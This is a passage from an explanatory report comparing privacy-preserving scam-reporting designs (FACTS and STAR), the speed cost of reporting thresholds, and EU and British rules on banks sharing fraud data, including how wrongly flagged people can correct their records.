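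FACTS counts complaints only approximately. For a threshold of 100, the proofs guarantee a chance of error below one in 1,000 only for messages with at most 33 complaints, which should stay hidden, or at least 137, which should be revealed. The system did much better in simulations, where the number of complaints needed to reveal a message usually varied by only a few per cent. But the proofs don't cover thresholds below 50, and Liu and colleagues say FACTS works best with thresholds in the hundreds.

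The reporting system adds little overhead. Sending a message takes about a tenth of a second longer, mostly because of network delay. The server has to handle complaints one at a time, which could limit it to about 432,000 a day if users have slow connections. That is still more than ten times the number of emails the British public sends to SERS each day.

The privacy guarantee assumes that the server follows the rules. A dishonest server could forge tags and blame anyone for a message. Even an honest one can see who complains and when, so if Alice messages Bob and Bob complains a minute later, it can guess that he complained about her message. A large enough group of dishonest users can also expose a harmless message, so Liu and colleagues suggest that a person review each message before the company acts.

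For scams, the bigger problem is that FACTS counts complaints by tag rather than by text. That works for a rumour that people forward. But if a scammer starts a new message for each of 1,000 targets, each message gets its own tag, and FACTS would record one complaint per tag, even if every message had the same wording.

No messaging service appears to have adopted FACTS. In 2024, Bell and Eskandarian published a successor that counts complaints exactly, which allows low thresholds. However, it needs an independent moderator to cooperate with the messaging company.

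### STAR: splitting a report into secret shares

*STAR* (Davidson, Genereux and colleagues, 2021) describes a method that suits scam reports better because it matches the reported value itself, which could be a scammer's phone number. The method was designed to let software companies collect usage statistics without learning anything unusual about a single user.

The method relies on secret sharing, which splits a secret so that a set number of people can recover it but a smaller group learns nothing. Suppose the threshold is three and the secret is 7. Each person who reports the same phone number gets the same curve, y = 7 + 2x + x², and gives the server one random point on it, such as (1, 10), (2, 15) or (3, 22). Only one quadratic curve passes through all three points, and its value at x = 0 is the secret, 7. With only two points, the secret could be any number. The real system does the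 same with much larger numbers.

This only works if strangers who report the same number get the same curve without contacting each other. Each phone therefore disguises the reported number and sends it to a "randomness server", which applies its own secret key and returns the result. The disguise hides the number from the server. The phone then removes the disguise, which leaves a long random-looking string that is the same on every phone that reported that number.

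The phone splits the string into three parts. It uses the first to make an encryption key, the second to choose the curve, and the third as a label. It then encrypts the reported number and any extra information, such as the text of the message. It sends the encrypted report, the label, and one point on the curve to a second server. The second server groups reports by label. Once a group reaches the threshold, the server can work out the key and read every report in the group.

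In the researchers' test of STAR, the second server took 20 seconds to process a million reports, and the whole system cost about $0.47 to run. STAR produces exact counts, whereas some older systems hide individual reports by adding random noise, which can obscure a real pattern when there are few reports.

The two servers must belong to organisations that don't secretly work together. The second server also learns how many reports match, even below the threshold. That could be useful for an early warning system, because a fast-growing group of matching reports would show that a campaign was under way, but the operator couldn't tell which number to block.

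STAR is weaker when the operator can guess the reported value. There are only about a billion possible British mobile numbers, so a dishonest operator could ask the randomness server about every one and then recognise reports that should have stayed hidden. At the speeds Davidson and colleagues measured, one processor core could answer a billion requests in about ten days, and 36 cores could do it in less than seven hours. To prevent this, the randomness server would have to limit how many requests it accepts. Full web addresses are much harder to guess than phone numbers.

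To make guessing harder, the randomness server regularly replaces its key, and phones hold their reports until it does. If the key changes every hour, a report waits about half an hour on average. Reports made under different keys also have different labels, so the second server can't match them. With hourly changes and a threshold of 20 reports, a campaign that drew five reports an hour would never be detected. Changing the key less often would let the server match more reports but would delay all of them.

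Davidson and colleagues said their code was already in large-scale use. Brave, the browser company where most of them worked, has used the method to collect usage statistics. Its researchers have since developed a successor called Nebula, in which devices submit only a random sample of their data. Sampling protects people better, but an early warning system would receive even fewer reports.

### What a privacy threshold costs in speed

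If a system protects privacy by hiding reports until a set number have arrived, it can't raise an alarm before then, and protecting privacy requires a much higher threshold than raising an alarm does. Lain and colleagues expected a campaign against 100 people to produce 8 to 25 reports. With a threshold of 20, eight reports would never reveal the campaign, and 25 would reveal it only once 20 had arrived. In Rozema and Davis's trial, the later reports arrived over many hours, so the twentieth could come too late to help.

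The table shows how many people a campaign must reach at once to have a 90% chance of crossing each threshold. The figures come from the same model as before, with the report rate and timings from the ETH Zurich experiment, and exclude any delay that STAR adds.

| Threshold | Within 30 minutes | With no time limit |
|---|---|---|
| 3 reports | 160 people | 57 people |
| 20 reports | 790 people | 280 people |
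| 50 reports | 1,800 people | 630 people |
| 100 reports | 3,400 people | 1,200 people |

A threshold of 100 reports would cause little delay in detecting a scam that reached 100,000 people, but it would completely hide a personalised campaign against a dozen.

Both designs also need exact matches. If AI words every message differently, no two reports will match, and the server can't compare their meaning because they are encrypted. People could instead report a phone number or bank account that the messages share, with the text attached. Once enough people had reported the same number or account, STAR would reveal all the attached texts, including any names or other personal details that the phones hadn't removed first. A scammer who used a different number for every ten targets would still stay below a threshold of 20.

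Hiding a report makes little sense when someone forwards a suspicious text, because they want someone to look at it. It is more useful when reports are automatic. A phone that detects a possible scam call could submit the caller's number through a system like STAR without asking the user. If the caller was really the user's doctor, other people's phones probably wouldn't flag the number, so the report would stay hidden.

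### What the law lets banks share

Banks can't hide everything behind a threshold, because they need to know which account to investigate. The EU's Payment Services Regulation will require them to share data about suspected fraud under set conditions. *Two EU sites, two clocks* (Berryman, 2026) reports that the EU's member states adopted the text by 27 votes to none on 29 October 2026. *Victims of Fake Bank Calls Would Get Their Money Back* (The Portugal Brief, 2026) reports that a European Parliament committee approved it on 1 December and that the final vote is due on 14 December. Most of the rules will apply 21 months after the regulation enters into force, which means autumn 2028 at the earliest.

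The Council of the EU's *Provisional agreement resulting from interinstitutional negotiations* (2026) lets a bank share data only to detect and prevent fraudulent payments, and only when it has "objectively justified reasons" to suspect a customer. An unusual payment isn't enough by itself, and the bank must explain its suspicion. It can share details of the payer, the recipient, the payment and the device, but not behavioural data about how a customer normally logs in.

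The text is less clear about whether banks can share data on a customer's other payments. Its explanatory introduction says they should share data only about the suspicious payment, not earlier or later ones, but the binding article lists the account's payment history as shareable. Courts can use the introduction to help interpret the article but not to override it, so banks may disagree about how much they can send.

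Payments can also reveal a person's health, religion or politics. Banks may process such data where necessary, but they must train their staff, restrict access, record who looks at the data and use protections such as pseudonymisation, which replaces names with codes. Pseudonymisation stops an employee from casually browsing a list of suspects, but it doesn't protect an innocent person from being blocked, because the bank must still be able to recognise its own customer.

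Britain already has a scheme of this kind. Cifas, a non-profit, runs a database in which banks and other members record people they believe have committed fraud, and members check it when somebody applies for an account or a loan. The table compares its rules with those in the EU regulation.

| | EU regulation | Cifas in Britain |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Detecting and preventing payment fraud | Preventing fraud and related financial crime |
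| Evidence needed to share | Objectively justified reasons for suspicion | Evidence strong enough to support a report to the police |
| Longest storage | Five years after the suspicious payment | Usually six years |
| Impact assessment | Banks assess the privacy risks together before they start sharing | Required by British data protection law if the risk to people is high |
| Correcting a mistake | General data protection rights | Complaint to the bank, then Cifas, then the Financial Ombudsman Service |

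Cifas requires stronger evidence, which should mean fewer innocent people on the list. But gathering it takes time, so Cifas is better at stopping a known fraudster from opening another account than at stopping a campaign in its first hour.

The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 has also made sharing easier in Britain. Organisations normally have to weigh their own interests against those of the person whose data they use, but the Act removes this requirement when they need the data to prevent or detect crime.

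### What privacy authorities objected to

In May 2024, the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's national privacy regulators, asked for more safeguards in the draft Payment Services Regulation so that monitoring payments for fraud wouldn't intrude on customers' privacy more than necessary. The Dutch regulator had gone further in 2022, when it warned that a bill to let banks pool customers' transactions would lead to mass surveillance. That bill was about money laundering, but the objection applies to fraud too, because banks would examine the payments of millions of innocent people to find a few criminals.

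Supporters of sharing reply that no single bank can see the whole pattern. The EU text gives the same reason for requiring banks to share. Britain's privacy regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office, said in November 2024 that data protection law was no excuse for failing to share information about scams, as long as organisations shared it responsibly and proportionately.

The agreed EU text addresses some of the objections. It limits storage, excludes behavioural data and covers only payments or customers that a bank already has reason to suspect, so it is far narrower than pooling every transaction. Banks must consult the regulator first if their assessment finds a high risk to people's privacy that safeguards would not remove.

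In other ways, the agreed text protects people less than the European Commission's original 2023 proposal. Under that proposal, a bank could assume it had enough evidence to share a recipient's account number once two of its customers had reported the account for fraud. The agreed text sets no number, so a single report can be enough if the bank finds it convincing. Banks can therefore act sooner, which helps when a criminal takes money from only one customer at each of ten banks. But one false or mistaken report can also more easily put an innocent person on the list.

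### Getting a wrongly flagged person off the list

The 2023 draft also said shared fraud data must not lead a bank to close a customer's account or affect whether another bank accepted them. The agreed text allows both, as long as the bank doesn't rely solely on another bank's information "without having assessed that information". Its introduction says closing an account should require a detailed investigation, and suggests monitoring the account more closely in the meantime. The article itself doesn't say how thorough the assessment must be, so a bank could try to justify a quick automated check.

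The woman who sold the bicycle might not know why her money had disappeared. When a recipient's bank sends back a suspicious payment, the regulation requires the sender's bank to tell the sender, but the same article contains no duty to tell the recipient. Rules against warning suspected money launderers may also prevent her bank from explaining.

If she does find out, the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives her the right to see her data and have mistakes corrected. A bank that corrects a mistake must also tell every organisation it shared the data with, unless that is impossible or would take disproportionate effort. Without this rule, she would have to find and persuade each bank in the pool separately. But a bank normally has a month to answer a request, and can take up to two more months if the case is complicated. South Korea's limit for most objections is five business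 days.

Deleting entries sooner would help people who never discover the mistake. Suppose banks share 100,000 new accounts a year and 2% of the entries are wrong. If nobody corrects them and banks keep them for the full five years, about 10,000 innocent people will be on the list at any time. With a one-year limit, there would be about 2,000.

Phone numbers should expire even sooner. Most of the scammers' numbers that Agarwal and colleagues tracked were out of service within ten weeks. Phone companies eventually give old numbers to new customers, so a blocklist that kept a number for five years could block calls from someone with no connection to the scammer.
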